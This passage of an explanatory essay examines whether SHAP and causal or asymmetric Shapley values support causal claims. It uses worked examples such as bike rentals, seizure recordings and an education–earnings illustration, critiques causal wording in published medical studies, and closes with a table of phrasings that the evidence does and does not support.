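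This advantage depends on the causal knowledge that the user supplies. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that a complete causal model is rarely available, and that even a known structure doesn't always allow the effect of an intervention to be calculated from the data. Their practical version requires less:

1. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order.
2. For each group, the user decides whether correlations within it come from a hidden common cause or from mutual influence.
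3. The software estimates the feature distribution from training data. Heskes and colleagues assume that it is multivariate normal.

One study applied causal Shapley values to bike rentals in Washington, with the long-term trend first in the causal order, the season second and the weather last. Two days in 2012, one in October and one in December, had temperatures of about 13 °C and predictions of 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Causal Shapley values also gave credit to the season, so the explanations differed between a day that was cool for October and one that was warm for December.

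Heskes and colleagues overstate what causal Shapley values measure when they write that each contribution aims to estimate the "total effect of that feature on the target". Their value function averages the model's output, so the contributions measure effects on the prediction, not on the target. In the proxy example, the marker is the only feature and its causal Shapley value is 1.6, yet it has no effect on the stay. A correct graph of the features would not change this, because it would not include how the features relate to the outcome.

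An assumed causal order can also create sparsity. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 if exactly one of two yes-or-no features is 1, with all four combinations equally likely. When the output is 1, each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.25. If the user declares that X1 precedes X2 in the causal order but has zero effect on it, the asymmetric Shapley values are 0 for X1 and 0.5 for X2. The attribution is now sparse, although the model and the data haven't changed.

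*Asymmetric Shapley values* presents this kind of sparsity as an advantage. The paper explains the predictions of a network that detects epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. To compute the asymmetric values, it adds each step only after all the earlier ones. Averaged over the data, these values fall by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values stay spread over the whole recording.

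This shows that the later steps add little once the first 25 are known, but not that the early steps matter more. According to the paper, each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, with no region systematically more predictive than another, so entering the steps in reverse order would probably concentrate the credit on the last steps. The comparison also uses a marginal value function for the ordinary Shapley values and a conditional one for the asymmetric values, which may explain some of the difference.

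The asymmetric approach is more informative when the order is hard to dispute. In a model of whether people earn more than $50,000, the paper placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, including education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for about 3 percentage points of the model's 85% accuracy. Sex therefore predicts income well through features such as occupation and working hours. These values measure sex's contribution to the model's accuracy, so they don't establish how much it affects anyone's income.

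The paper warns that incorrect causal relationships would negate the method's benefits, and asks users to have a domain expert verify the relationships they assume. Kumar and colleagues regard this sensitivity to prior knowledge as a significant limitation, while the paper considers it inherent in the method's flexibility, and both descriptions are fair. An analyst can show how much the values depend on the assumed causal order by computing them under each plausible order and reporting the differences.

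*Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to learn the causal graph from the data instead. It uses the PC algorithm to infer links between variables from conditional independences, then uses IDA to estimate effect sizes from the resulting graph. The standard PC algorithm assumes no hidden common causes, an assumption that a case like the proxy example violates. The paper tests the method on synthetic data with known causal structures and on real datasets, partly with an insertion test. The synthetic data can show whether the method recovers the right effects, but an insertion test only measures how the model responds to its inputs.

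### Similar cases are a selected group

Neighbourhood values introduce a further risk, because a relationship among similar cases can differ from the relationship in the whole population without either being causal. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues checked the two sign reversals described earlier against correlations in the data:

| Data | Feature and outcome | Correlation overall | Subpopulation | Correlation there |
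|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | temperature and number of rentals | 0.47 | normalised temperature within 0.05 of 0.82 | −0.08 |
| Boston housing | percentage of lower-status residents and home value | −0.76 | percentage within 1 point of 18.76% | 0.15 |

They conclude that warmth generally increases rentals but reduces them on very hot days, and that lower-status populations can increase a home's value. These are claims about effects on actual rentals and home values, and the correlations do not support them.

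Correlations shrink in any narrow slice of the data, even if the relationship stays the same. Suppose a slice has a tenth of a feature's usual spread, with the same slope and the same random variation in the outcome. A correlation of 0.47 would fall to 0.05, and one of −0.76 would weaken to −0.12. The small local correlations are therefore not evidence of a changed relationship. The change of sign is better evidence, but its strength depends on the number of cases. With 100 cases, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.10, so −0.08 would be compatible with no reversal.

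Even a precise local correlation can have other explanations. The hottest days may also differ from other days in humidity or in how many people are away on holiday. In the housing data, home prices may affect local incomes rather than the reverse, because people with low incomes move to places where homes are cheap.

A neighbourhood defined by several features can also make a real effect appear to have the opposite sign. Suppose X is a person's education and U is an unrecorded skill, both independent and standard normal. Earnings equal X + 2 × U, so each unit of education raises earnings by 1. A test score equals X + U. Among people with similar test scores, those with more education tend to have less of the skill and therefore earn less.

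The table gives the slope of earnings on education when the neighbourhood weights use education and the test score, without rescaling.

| Bandwidth | Slope of earnings on education |
|---|---|
| infinite | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.78 |
| close to 0 | close to −1 |

The best model that uses education and the test score is 2 × score − education, which predicts earnings exactly. Its input effect for education is −1. If a person gained one unit of education, their test score would also rise by one point, so both the prediction and their earnings would rise by 2 − 1 = 1. The slope among similar people is negative, like the input effect, and someone who compared the two might take the agreement as confirmation that the effect is causal. Agreement between a neighbourhood attribution and a local correlation is evidence that the model fits the data there, not evidence of causation.

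### Causal wording in published studies

The SHAP software documentation includes an article by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, which warns against assuming that interpretation tools can identify which features decision makers should manipulate. It concludes that interpreting flexible predictive models will fail to answer causal questions accurately in many common situations (quoted in the blog *What I Read*, 2021).

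Medical papers now often warn against treating attributions as causal. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology*, a review, describes SHAP as by far the most widely adopted attribution technique in the medical and oncology literature, but cautions that its popularity is not evidence of causal or mechanistic validity. The review also notes that features in such data are often correlated, for example because the body regulates some genes together. A short list of genes from such a model could easily include one member of a correlated group and omit the one that matters.

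Some papers still describe SHAP results in causal terms. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* credits an earlier study with using SHAP to reveal a "non-linear dose-effect relationship" between heavy metal exposure and the risk of coronary heart disease. That phrase implies that exposure changes the risk itself. SHAP could show only that the model's predicted risk varied non-linearly with the recorded exposure, which might happen even if exposure were just a marker for poverty or smoking.

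*Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with brain haemorrhages, states that SHAP does not infer causality and that readers should treat its interpretations as hypotheses. Yet the same passage is headed "SHAP and causal inference analysis", which could easily lead a reader who skims the headings to think the study had established causes. The passage describes a graph of hypothesised causal pathways and a counterfactual SHAP analysis of borderline patients. Drawing a graph does not test it, and changing a patient's entries in a model shows only how those inputs affect the model's prediction.

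Some of the guidance is also too weak. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a systematic review, advises biomedical researchers to combine attributions with checks such as clinician review and controlled user studies before inferring clinical meaning. Clinicians can spot implausible features, and user studies can show whether an explanation helps people, but neither would expose a plausible proxy such as the blood marker.

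*Decoding the genomic symphony*, a review of research on brain disorders, describes steps better suited to estimating effects on an outcome. Researchers define the causal quantity, set out the assumed causal structure, often as a graph, and assess those assumptions. They then choose a model and run robustness checks. The central concern is confounding, in which a common cause affects both the feature and the outcome. None of these steps requires an attribution, though an attribution may help researchers choose which features to study.

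### Wording that the evidence permits

A careful statement names what changes and what responds. Words such as "drives", "impact" and "risk factor" leave this open, and many readers will assume that they refer to the outcome. The following wording uses the examples above:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal attribution | "Of the recorded features, the marker accounts for all of the difference between this patient's predicted stay and the average prediction." | "The marker is lengthening this patient's stay." |
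| Neighbourhood attribution | "Compared with similar days, this day's temperature contributes negatively to the predicted number of rentals." | "Very hot weather reduces rentals." |
| Queries of the model | "Raising the education entry by 1, with the test score unchanged, lowers predicted earnings by 1." | "More education would lower this person's predicted earnings." |
| The model and a causal graph of the features | "If education raises the test score by 1 per unit, one more unit of education would raise predicted earnings by 1." | "One more unit of education would raise earnings by 1." |
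| A randomised trial | "In this trial, lowering the marker by 1 did not detectably shorten the average stay." | "The marker has no effect in any patient." |

The phrase "of the recorded features" is particularly important when reporting a sparse attribution, because readers may otherwise assume the analysis ruled out every other cause.

Researchers who use a sparse attribution to decide what to test should also consider features that correlate strongly with the ones it lists. In the lung example, the symptom score gets 80% of the credit and has a correlation of 0.67 with exposure to the pollutant. A trial that only relieved the symptoms would find no effect on the damage. Studying the correlated features too would include the pollutant, which causes the damage.
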